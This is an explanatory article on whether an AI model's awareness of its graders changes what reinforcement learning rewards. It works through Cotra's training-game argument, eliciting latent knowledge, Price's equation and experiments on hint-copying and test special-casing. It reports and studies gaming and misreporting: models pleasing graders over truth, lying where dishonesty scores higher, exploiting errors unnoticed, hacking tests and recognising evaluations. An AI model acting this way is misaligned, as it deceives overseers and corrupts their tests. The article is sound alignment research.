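# Whether a Model's Knowledge of Its Graders Changes What Training Selects

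## Graders, trained policies and awareness of being trained

Developers train large language models, which are neural networks that produce text, partly on scores. The model writes an answer, a *grader* rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more common. The grader may be a person, a second model or an automatic test, and it makes mistakes. Capable models contain a lot of information about how developers train and test them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether this information changes what training produces. Some expect a model that has it to learn to give the answers that graders approve, whether or not they are true. Others hold that it makes no difference.

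### How scores change a model

Training starts with pretraining, which uses no grader. The model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting system continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large pretrained model that was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced the right name, then continued with unrelated scraps of web text about the governor of Florida and an online gambling law. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences.

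Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out a common version in four steps. The model samples several answers to one prompt. The grader gives each a score, r. The training program then works out each answer's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

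A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Finally, the program adjusts the network's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose one of four answers passes a test and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would not change the parameters. The calculation uses no information about an answer's quality except its score.

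After many such rounds the model follows some *policy*, a mapping from inputs to outputs, which depends heavily on the kind of grader used. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes training on human feedback, on feedback from other AI systems, and on automatic checks of outcomes. Human judgment is expensive, so developers seldom have people score every answer. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people compare pairs of answers, and a second language model, the *reward model*, is trained to predict those comparisons and then scores the answers. For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without people and compare the final answer with a key or run the program against a set of tests.

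None of these graders is always reliable. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic graders and found that different graders make different kinds of errors. When rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of formatting. Software tests can accept wrong repairs. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from one standard set of programming repairs, an attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. One language model used to judge mathematical answers accepted about a third of the wrong ones.

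### Two policies that agree almost everywhere

Suppose developers train a model to summarize medical papers, and a human rater scores each summary after reading only the paper's abstract. Nearly all the abstracts are accurate, but one reports that a drug helped patients in general, although the detailed results show a benefit only in patients under sixty. The model has the full paper, and its network represents the narrower finding. A summary that reports this finding looks mistaken to the rater and scores badly, while one that repeats the abstract's error scores well because the rater cannot see the error.

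A *truthful policy* gives the answer the model believes is true, so it reports the narrower finding. A *grader-pleasing policy* gives the answer the grader will score highest, true or not, so it repeats the abstract. The misleading paper is a *disagreement case*, an input where the true answer is not the one the grader scores highest. The other papers are *agreement cases*, where the two policies write the same summary and earn the same score.

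Both definitions concern only outputs. A model could carry out the grader-pleasing policy in this example by working out what the rater has read, or by a simple habit of trusting abstracts, with no representation of a rater at all. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction between a policy's outputs and how the model produces them.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the best-known earlier statement of the contrast. In its example, an AI system runs a vault containing a diamond. The system includes a predictor, which takes a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the forecast video and approve the plans that seem to leave the diamond safe. But some plans would look safe on video because they involve tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond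 for a fake. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, since otherwise it could not forecast the doctored video.

Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a *reporter*, a further part of the network that answers questions about what the predictor represents, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train the reporter on simple situations in which people can be confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. Two quite different reporters would pass this training:

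- The *direct translator* takes the predictor's own picture of the situation and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as the answer.

In the hard cases, the honest reporter would reveal the tampering and the human simulator would conceal it. If the people who label the training data never make a mistake, the two have identical error during training and the data cannot separate them. If the labelers make even one systematic mistake, the human simulator copies it and fits the data better. The structure is very close to the summarizer's, except that the reporter learns from labels and the summarizer learns from scores on its own attempts. Another important difference is that the human simulator contains a model of a person by definition, whereas a grader-pleasing policy need not contain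 a model of anyone.

How much there is to dispute depends on how often the grader errs. Rad and colleagues describe a grader by two rates, the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. They show that training makes wrong answers rarer if the first rate is higher, and makes them spread until they dominate if it is lower. Experiments on Python programming tasks reproduced this reversal. Training with a grader that favors wrong answers would produce wrong answers whatever the model knows about the grader, and developers would soon notice. Random mistakes by a better grader do surprisingly limited damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the experimenters had flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. With clean rewards, the score was 75.85%. The dispute is about mistakes that are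 rare but regular, like the rater's trust in abstracts, because a policy can come to match regular mistakes but not random ones. It is uncertain how rare these mistakes would have to be to stop mattering. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if 10,000 examples were enough to teach the honest reporter, training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

### What a model may know about its training

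*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge that it is a model being trained or tested, and of how it is scored. *Grader knowledge* is the part about who or what does the grading and what they reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) treats situational awareness as a skill. A model has this skill to the extent that it identifies which of its general knowledge applies to itself and its circumstances, and uses that knowledge when choosing what to do. Researchers can test for the skill through behavior, and having it does not imply that the model is conscious.

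This awareness also comes in degrees. *Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022), an essay on how advanced AI might escape human control, gives examples along a scale. Video game characters have none. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could state that OpenAI had trained it but could not consistently use such facts. A dog understands that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren draw subtler conclusions about their teachers. Cotra expects a sufficiently capable model to resemble a student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

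The expectation rests on how much evidence such a model would have. Pretraining text describes machine learning at length, and human feedback carries information about what people notice and like. Developers also want models that can do AI research, which requires understanding how reward signals work. Ngo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its own architecture and training.

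By 2026, models' knowledge of their graders was visible during training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no tasks of that kind. The model also speculated about hidden tests and about how a scoring program might work. Models do not always write about this awareness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity in Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing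 about it.

Grader knowledge in this sense can be wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model may correctly identify a test of alignment and still misjudge which answer the test rewards. For instance, it may conclude that it should follow a dangerous instruction when the intended behavior is to refuse.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

*Reward hacking* means earning reward by a route the designers did not intend, and it requires no knowledge of graders. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated robot claw that people trained to grasp a ball by scoring camera images of its attempts. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and people rewarded it because this looked like a grasp. The policy could have learned this without representing cameras or people, just by repeating movements that had scored well.

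Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their standard example of what falls outside this definition is a boat-racing program that learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points without finishing the race. The program hacked its reward without representing a grader. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task, since the same model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

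A reward-seeker does not have to hack anything. A coding model that believes the tests check every requirement, and writes a correct program for that reason, is seeking reward while doing exactly what its developers wanted. Wherever the grader is right, a reward-seeker's outputs match those of a model that simply aims to do the task. Reasoning about graders does not by itself make a model a reward-seeker, because a model can consider what a grader would approve and then disregard it. In the o3 run, reasoning about graders and oversight rose while Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw very little successful reward hacking in the training environments. Whether trained models let their beliefs about graders steer them has to be measured.

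A reward-seeker can also fail to carry out the grader-pleasing policy. If it has false beliefs about its grader, it will give answers that the grader marks down. The summarizer with a habit of trusting abstracts will carry out the policy, at least on medical papers, without seeking reward.

### The claim that awareness pushes training toward graders

Cotra makes the most often cited argument for this worry. Cotra imagines a company that trains one very capable model on a wide range of tasks, using human feedback and automatic scores, and takes only the obvious safety measures. This training, Cotra argues, would push the model to *play the training game*: to make its behavior look as good as possible to the people scoring it, while knowingly disregarding their intent wherever it conflicts with a higher score.

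Cotra argues that because human judgment contains systematic errors, a model that knows better than its evaluators on some question will predictably score lower for an honest answer than for the answer they believe. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, and the model had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have scored higher by keeping quiet. A capable, situationally aware model can recognize such opportunities. Training therefore favors being honest only when honesty scores best over being honest all the time, even if the exceptions are few. The two strategies could score equally well only if the training data held no situation in which the model could tell that dishonesty would raise its score. Cotra suspects that training would favor playing the training game even then, but does not defend this view.

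On this account, the conclusion would still hold with more careful evaluators, because they would change only which people the model has to satisfy and which of their errors remain. That reply is persuasive as long as some regular errors remain and the model can find them. It is less helpful for judging how much those errors would matter if they became extremely rare, and the essay gives no estimate of how rare they would have to be before training stopped responding to them.

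Ngo and colleagues focus instead on how situational awareness could make reward hacking harder to correct. Ordinary reward hacking tends to be crude, and developers who spot it can penalize it. A policy that can reason about flaws in its own feedback could behave as intended most of the time and exploit an error only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo and colleagues call this *situationally-aware reward hacking*. It might include matching answers to a supervisor's stated opinions, or telling only lies that the available tools for inspecting a network's internals could not expose. Penalties then have a perverse effect, since they remove only the misbehavior that people catch. They expect training to encourage situational awareness anyway, because knowing what people want from AI systems and where those systems usually fail also helps a model score well on many honest tasks.

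In Cotra's argument, knowledge of the graders lets the model find and exploit the disagreement cases. In Ngo and colleagues' argument, it also helps the resulting behavior survive attempts to train it away. Both arguments depend on this knowledge changing either which outputs the model produces during training or which internal process training strengthens. The objection that training selects only on behavior challenges that requirement.

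## The argument that knowledge of graders makes no difference

The objection is that scores depend on a model's outputs, so two models that give the same answers earn the same scores, whatever they know about the grader. Comparing the two policies' answers on every training input should therefore be enough to show whether grader knowledge helps the grader-pleasing policy. Each input is either an agreement case or a disagreement case.

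### The two cases

In an agreement case, the two policies give the same answer and earn the same reward, so the reward favors neither. Even a model that knows a great deal about its grader gains nothing from that knowledge here, because it would have given the same answer without it.

In a disagreement case, training favors the grader-pleasing policy because repeating the grader's mistake earns more. A version of the medical summarizer that has worked out what its rater reads and a version that simply trusts abstracts write the same misleading summary and get the same score. On this argument, knowledge of the grader changes nothing in either case, and so it changes nothing overall.

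The argument is easy to write in symbols. Let e be the fraction of training inputs that are disagreement cases, and let d be the average extra reward that the grader-pleasing answer earns on each of them. On the other inputs the difference is zero. The grader-pleasing policy's average lead in reward is then

lead = (1 − e) × 0 + e × d = e × d

Both quantities depend on the questions and the grader. No term stands for what the model knows.

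Suppose a model trains on 1,000 questions and the grader is right about 970 of them. The grader gives 1 point to an answer it accepts and 0 to any other, so e is 0.03 and d is 1. A truthful policy that knows every answer scores 970 and the grader-pleasing policy scores 1,000, a lead of 30 points, or 0.03 per question. But the truthful policy gets all 1,000 questions right, and the grader-pleasing policy only 970. Now suppose two models both follow the grader-pleasing policy, one because it knows the grader in detail and the other because its habits happen to match the grader's 30 mistakes. Both score 1,000, so the difference in their knowledge does not affect the reward.

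The argument is not reassuring about honesty, because anyone who accepts it also accepts that the grader-pleasing policy wins whenever the grader makes mistakes that a policy can match. That is a large part of what Cotra claims about models that play the training game. The disagreement is about whether the model's awareness of its grader helps that policy win.

### The case for the objection

One reply to this argument is that a model has to know its grader to find the grader's mistakes. Defenders of the argument can answer that if a mistake follows a pattern, such as a rater always trusting abstracts, repeated scores can teach a model the pattern without any information about who is scoring. The robot claw that seemed to grasp a ball could have learned that behavior this way. If a mistake follows no pattern, even a model that understands the grader well cannot predict it. This answer is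 good but incomplete, because a regular mistake could occur too rarely for a model to learn it from scores alone.

DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, gives the objection some support. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes a form of reward hacking that R1 learned in training, which was to give a final answer even when it had no idea what the answer was. The written reasoning behind this hack never looked like an attempt to guess the reward and work out how to exploit it. By the post's guess, R1 was also already trying as hard as it could on mathematics problems after about 10 of its 10,000 training steps. If so, nearly all the remaining training would have gone into learning which mathematical strategies work, leaving little room for grader knowledge to matter.

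Parts of the objection appear in the discussion that followed Cotra's essay. In one exchange, collected in *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, a reader writing as "Not Relevant" argued that the habits that earn reward before a model becomes situationally aware should keep earning it afterwards. In this reader's view, working out what people reward is not very complicated, so a model that already does it reliably is under little pressure to start valuing reward for its own sake. Valuing reward would change the model's behavior only in cases of operator error or other very rare events.

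Cotra replied that they differ slightly in nearly every complex training episode, because a model could do a little better by thinking about the reward and being slightly less than forthright, for instance by covering up minor flaws in its work. In the symbols above, Cotra is claiming that e is large even if d is small. If 90% of inputs offered such an opportunity and each was worth 0.02 points, the lead would be 0.018 per question, more than half the lead in the example with 30 outright mistakes. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks disagreement cases are too rare to matter, but it is weaker evidence that knowledge is what lets a model collect the extra reward. Not Relevant found the reply convincing but asked whether training would more easily build in each small trick directly or get the model to derive the tricks by reasoning about reward.

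The same division into two cases can also support the worry. *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, a post based on a conversation with Paul Christiano, argues that labeling errors favor the training game over the behavior developers intended, and that even perfect labels would not count against it. The post concludes that the training game is very likely by default. But it compares a model that knowingly pleases its graders with one that does what its developers intended, while the objection compares a model that pleases its graders knowingly with one that does so by habit. The post's argument therefore does not show that training would favor the knowing model over the habitual one.

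### What it would mean for developers

If the formula is right, developers can reduce the grader-pleasing policy's lead only by making the grader wrong less often or by reducing the reward the policy gains from each mistake. In the 1,000-question example, correcting 20 of the raters' 30 mistakes would cut the lead from 30 points to 10, while removing everything the model knows about the raters would leave it at 30. Developers would therefore do better to improve grading than to limit what models know.

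Limiting that knowledge would also make a model less valuable. Cotra expects human evaluators to deliberately teach a capable model some facts about its situation to make it a better assistant, and argues that censoring every clue would remove much of the model's economic value. Someone could fully accept Cotra's worry and still agree with the objection on this practical point.

Cotra's point that more careful evaluators would still make some errors does little to weaken the objection, because fewer mistakes still mean a smaller lead. A more serious problem is that developers have reasons to care about awareness that the formula does not cover. OpenAI regards some forms of situational awareness as undesirable and studies how to mitigate them. Models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and OpenAI is concerned that future models could use such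 awareness to get around oversight. A model that recognizes a test can make the test less informative even if its awareness had no effect on the policy that training produced. So even a sound version of the objection would justify ignoring grader knowledge only as a cause of what training selects, not when developers test the finished model.

### Four assumptions

The conclusion that knowledge makes no difference depends on four assumptions:

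1. In agreement cases, both policies succeed equally often.
2. Training is equally likely to find either policy.
3. An update depends only on the final output, and not on the reasoning or computation behind it.
4. The reward earned in training settles which policy results and how it behaves later.

The 1,000-question example made agreement cases look simple by supposing that the model knew every answer. Real models fail at many tasks, and thinking about the grader could change how often they fail. A programming task may leave some requirements unstated, for example, and a model that asks itself what the tests probably check may write a correct program more often. If g is the average extra reward this earns in each agreement case, the lead becomes

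lead = (1 − e) × g + e × d

With g at 0.01, the 970 agreement cases add 9.7 points to the 30 points from the disagreement cases. If the grader were wrong about only one question in 1,000, the agreement cases would contribute about 10 points and the single disagreement case would contribute 1. Improving the grader further would then leave most of the lead in place.

The extra reward could also be zero or negative, because a model that guesses wrongly about its grader will do worse. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* leans this way, arguing that models have trouble guessing how a particular answer will be graded and that training would more efficiently teach a particular character that tries in the right way. It also predicts, with 90% confidence, that instructing a model to think about the process that generated its training examples would not help it learn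 from fewer of them. A commenter objected that a late version of one OpenAI model tried at great length to guess what the reward looked like. The post's author replied that the examples came from environments whose prompts pointed toward scheming. Frequent guessing also does not show that the guesses raised the model's score.

Knowledge of graders could matter in agreement cases for another reason. Developers sometimes construct situations where lying appears to be rewarded, then penalize the model for lying. Cotra expects a situationally aware model to estimate the likelihood that it is in such a situation. A model that pleases graders out of habit would lie and lose reward, while one that recognized the situation would answer honestly and keep it. The two models would therefore give different outputs, although the objection treats them as interchangeable.

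The argument assumes that training is equally likely to find either policy, but training can reward an answer only after the model has tried it. Suppose the model makes four attempts at each question, and in one disagreement case it gives the grader's mistaken answer once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that any of the four attempts contains that answer is about 0.04%. Usually all four score zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If knowledge of the grader raised the rate to one attempt in ten, the chance would be about 34%. The reward for the mistaken answer is the same in both cases, but the model that knows about the grader is far more likely to receive it. *Out of context tutorial* describes the extreme possibility, in which a model has learned from pretraining how its tests work and exploits their flaws the first time it encounters them.

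Even without this search problem, training might reach one policy more easily than the other. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* suggests, based on intuition, that doing whatever gets treated as intended behavior is a simpler rule than doing what was intended. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* predicts that the mostly benign patterns of human text will instead favor doing what was intended. The objection could still hold despite either imbalance if grader knowledge did not alter it, but it fails if knowing about the grader makes the grader-pleasing policy easier to reach.

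The reward in reinforcement learning usually depends only on outputs, which can make the third assumption look like a plain fact. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they take account only of a model's visible actions and the state of the world, and it counts standard game-playing rewards and human feedback on language models among them. But an update changes a network's parameters, and its effect may depend on how the model produced the output. Suppose the two summarizers write identical summaries and receive identical scores. If only the first reasoned about the rater before writing, the update may strengthen reasoning about raters in the first and a habit of trusting abstracts in the second. The third assumption is false if updates work this way. In *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*,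 Cotra takes for granted that they do, and that the update after a successful manipulative act strengthens whatever inclinations led the model to try it.

The fourth assumption combines two claims, either of which could be false. One is that training produces the policy with the highest reward. When Cotra wrote that training would select the strategy of working out how to get the most reward, the alignment researcher Alex Turner asked where that selection would come from. Cotra answered that it would come from gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time. The formula assumes that gradient descent reliably reaches the highest-scoring strategy, but whether it does is a separate question.

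The other claim is that equal reward in training means equal behavior afterwards. A comment on *3 levels of threat obfuscation* gives a counterexample that involves no situational awareness, from the video game CoinRun. Developers want a program to collect a coin, but in training the coin is at the right-hand side of the level. A program that aims for the right-hand side also earns high reward, and it behaves differently from one that aims for the coin only when the coin is somewhere else.

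Two models that please the same grader could behave differently when the grader changes. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A summarizer that trusts abstracts by reflex and one that works out what its rater wants could finish training with the same score. If a new rater reads every paper in full, the first will keep repeating the abstracts' errors. The second will start reporting what the papers found if it learns of the change, and will go back to the abstracts if the old rater returns.

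## What training reinforces when the grader is right

A grader that never errs produces no disagreement cases, so if the objection is right, training with one will neither encourage nor discourage a model's use of what it knows about the grader. Such a grader gives a clean test of two of the objection's four assumptions: that both policies succeed equally often in agreement cases, and that an update depends only on the final output.

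### One update, token by token

Once the training program has worked out each answer's advantage, it has to change the network. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use a simple version of this step, in which the program adjusts the parameters to reduce

loss = −average of [A × log π(y | x)]

The average is over all the sampled answers. x is the prompt, y is one sampled answer, A is its advantage, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so log π(y | x) is a sum with one term for each token in the answer, and A multiplies every term. Training therefore raises the probability of every token in a better-than-average answer and lowers the probability of every token in a worse-than-average one. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers,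 the reasoning tokens are part of y, so training changes their probabilities in the same direction, even when the grader reads only the final answer.

Suppose a coding model attempts one task eight times, and six of its programs pass a reliable set of tests. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failing attempt about −1.73. In three of the passing attempts and one of the failing ones, the model wrote a sentence about what the tests probably check. Training reinforces that sentence three times with a weight of 0.58 and discourages it once with a weight of 1.73, so the effects roughly cancel. The sentence appeared in half of the successes and half of the failures, so it had no connection with success. If neither failing attempt had contained it, training would have made reasoning about tests more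 common, even though every score was correct.

If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, the task doesn't change the model, whatever it wrote while producing them. The objection is strongest here. Training can go for long stretches with no signal. In an experiment from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal when the reward depended only on outcomes, and the model's true score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714. Training on an exact check of the process behind each answer raised the score to 0.871 on average.

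With this loss, a model learns only from prompts on which some attempts score better than others. Whether reasoning about the grader becomes more common depends on how often it appears in the better attempts compared with the worse ones.

### How a trait spreads without being the target

Soubki and colleagues derive an exact expression for this dependence. They start with a trait score s, which measures how much of some property an answer has. For example, s could be 1 if the written reasoning mentions a grader and 0 if it does not. The trait's level T is the average of s over the prompts and the model's answers to them.

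An update changes the probability of each prompt and answer from p to p′. Let ω = p′/p, so that an answer with ω = 1.2 has become 20% more probable. Averaged over the old policy, ω is exactly 1, because the new probabilities still have to add up to 1. This requires that the update give no probability to answers that were impossible before. Any average under the new policy can then be written as an average under the old one, with each answer weighted by ω. If E stands for an average under the old policy and s′ for the trait score after the update, the change in the trait's level is

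T′ − T = E[ω s′] − E[s]

Adding and subtracting E[ω s] gives

T′ − T = (E[ω s] − E[s]) + E[ω (s′ − s)]

Since ω averages 1, the first bracket is the covariance of ω and s, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

T′ − T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω (s′ − s)]

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. The first term, *selection*, is positive when the answers that became more probable have more of the trait than average. The second, *transmission*, is the change in the trait score of the same answer. Transmission is zero for a trait that anyone can read from the text, such as whether an answer mentions a grader, because the update doesn't change the answer's text. It can be nonzero for traits inside the network, because an updated model may process the same text differently.

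The equation holds for any change in a policy, including a random one. Soubki and colleagues make clear that it accounts for changes between two saved versions of a model and does not forecast them. The reward contributes ω, because training makes highly scored answers more probable. A trait that is more common in those answers will then spread even if it does not affect the reward. The researchers call this *trait hitchhiking* and compare it to Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

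Training can reinforce a trait that accompanies success without causing it. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues gave every answer a hidden quality that set its chance of reward. They also gave some answers a trait that had no influence on reward. The trait spread over 2,000 updates when it was more common among high-quality answers and declined when it was less common among them. Reasoning about graders could spread the same way if it tended to accompany careful work, even if it contributed nothing to the result.

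The trained model would reason about graders more than before, even if, as a defender of the objection could fairly reply, the knowledge in this case only accompanied the rewarded answers without improving them. The comparison also has to hold among answers to the same prompt, because the advantage subtracts each group's average reward. If a model mentions graders mostly on easy tasks, training doesn't reinforce those mentions merely because the tasks are easy.

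### A worked example with a perfect grader

Imagine a model that has two ways of answering a set of questions. It can work the problem out, which succeeds 60% of the time, or it can follow some cue in the prompt, which succeeds 90% of the time. At first it follows the cue in 20% of its samples. The grader gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, and never makes a mistake. If the update reweights answers in proportion to their reward, only right answers keep any probability, and each approach ends up with its share of the right answers:

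| Approach | Share before | Success rate | Right answers per sample | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 27% |
| Work it out | 80% | 60% | 0.48 | 73% |

Right answers make up 0.66 of all samples, and 0.18 is about 27% of that. Price's equation gives the same result. Right answers have ω = 1/0.66, or about 1.52, and wrong ones have ω = 0, so E[ω s] is 0.18/0.66 = 0.273. Subtracting the original share of 0.2 gives a covariance of 0.073. If the success rates were equal, the covariance would be zero and the share would stay at 20%.

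Actual updates are usually much smaller than this, but small differences add up. If the success rates stayed fixed, cue-following would reach 36% after a second round of the same size and about 94% after ten. In practice, the model would also get better at working problems out. Once working them out succeeded 90% of the time, cue-following would stop spreading, and if it became more reliable than the cue, cue-following would shrink. How much cue-following remained would depend on which approach improved first.

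The share of disagreement cases, e in the objection's formula, is zero here, but following the cue still earns 0.3 more per question. The first assumption therefore fails whenever the cue helps and the model cannot yet solve every task. A model's guess about its tests could be a helpful cue or a misleading one. If following it succeeded only 50% of the time, its share would fall from 20% to about 17% in one round. The example does not show whether real models' guesses help or mislead, but it replaces the objection's "no difference" with a quantity that experimenters can measure.

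### Models that learned to copy hints

Soubki and colleagues tested this kind of selection on a real but very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters. They trained it on arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Most prompts also suggested an answer, for example by saying that another person had picked option D. The reward was 1 for the correct letter and 0 for anything else, so agreeing with the suggestion was not rewarded in itself.

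In five conditions, the hint named the correct option 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a sixth condition had no hint. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight sampled answers per question, for a total of 12,800 answers. The experimenters ran every condition three times, using the same underlying questions across conditions.

To measure the effect, they asked each model the same 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They compared how often the model chose the first wrong option when the hint named it and when the hint named the other one. A model that ignored hints would score 0, and one that always copied them would score 1. This design separates copying from ordinary mistakes, because a model that just guesses badly will choose the same wrong option equally often under both hints.

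Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. The sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

The dividing line is about where the worked example predicts. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. A hint that is also right 25% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other options, carries no information, so copying it is no better than guessing. Copying a hint that is right half the time gives the right answer twice as often as guessing, but is still much worse than doing the arithmetic, which would earn full marks. However, the experimenters limited answers to 16 tokens, which left the model almost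 no room to write out a calculation.

The group-relative update may also have kept the models copying the hint instead of trying arithmetic. Once a model copies the hint in all eight of its attempts, the attempts are either all right or all wrong, so every advantage is zero and training no longer pushes the model toward arithmetic. Even with a perfect grader, training can therefore leave a model with a habit that earns only half the available reward.

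This is strong evidence against the first assumption, but it is not evidence that grader knowledge matters. The cue was a suggestion in a prompt that did not mention grading. The model did not need to represent a grader to produce this result, and a model of this size probably knew little about one. For use of the cue to spread in more capable models, it would still have to work better than whatever else the model can currently do. A stronger model with room to reason would solve these questions and gain little from a hint that was right half the time. It might still gain from thinking about its tests on tasks that are hard for it.

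### Traits inside the network

Grader awareness does not always appear in what a model writes, so it matters whether selection also acts on internal activity. Soubki and colleagues examined this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 features. At the start, five tended to be active in correct answers, five tended to be active in incorrect answers, and five were almost unrelated to correctness.

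The first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the third stayed near its starting level overall. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, though the model's accuracy kept improving afterward. The experimenters froze the part of the network they were measuring, so the same text always produced the same reading and transmission was zero. The changes estimated with Price's equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. An internal feature can therefore spread because it accompanies right answers, even though nobody rewarded it. The features had no labels, and none of them is known to represent graders.

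When training could change the whole network, transmission became important for some features. Its average size was about 55% of the observed change for features linked to correct answers, but only about 2% for those linked to incorrect ones. Selection and transmission had opposite effects on one feature. Over the first three updates of one run, selection raised its level by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the level fell. Fresh samples confirmed the opposite signs in all three runs. Developers who track grader awareness with a fixed internal measure could have the same problem, because the reading might fall when the network changes how it represents that awareness, even if training still favors answers in which it is active.

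### The same honest answers, with reasoning about hacks

When a model writes out its reasoning, part of the third assumption can be settled without an experiment. The loss covers every token, so two attempts with different reasoning produce different updates even if they end in the same program. Finding out whether that difference noticeably affects later behavior takes an experiment. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce a reward hacker from honest answers alone.

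They used supervised finetuning, not reinforcement learning. In supervised finetuning, a model learns to reproduce a fixed set of answers, and no grader scores the model's own attempts. In the loss above, every answer in the set counts as having an advantage of +1.

The task was to write short programs, and each prompt included test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating some input as a special case, which the experimenters counted as a hack. They proceeded in three steps:

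1. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, that told it to pass the tests even by special-casing and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They removed the hacks. They chose honest solutions from ten attempts at each problem, screened them with a language model acting as judge, and read through many of them by hand. This left 146 honest solutions.
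3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the system prompt deleted.

On new problems of the same kind, the resulting model hacked significantly more often than the baseline. A second model, trained on honest solutions with the system prompt left in place, hacked less often than before. Both training sets contained only honest answers, so the answers alone cannot explain why one model hacked more and the other less.

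Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning that came with the answers. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was incorrect. In one passage, the model considered a workaround for the incorrect expectations, then decided to start with the correct logic and wrote an honest program. Without the system prompt, nothing in the context called for such thoughts, so the model learned to have them unprompted. On this account, training taught the model to consider hacking more often, which led it to hack more often.

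A rival explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up traits from another model's text through statistical patterns that have no visible connection with the trait. This works mainly between copies of the same base model, so the experimenters also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a great deal, but every model hacked more than it did when trained with the system prompt left in. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

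Several commenters asked for a test that trains on the final programs without any reasoning, and one predicted that most of the effect would disappear. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. Until someone runs it, the claim that the reasoning caused the increase is plausible but unproven. In the post's most striking comparison, training on honest solutions without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. Another commenter objected that the ordinary training kept the instruction to hack, which could have taught the model to hack only on request. That criticism seems right, and the comparison makes the effect look more dramatic than it is.

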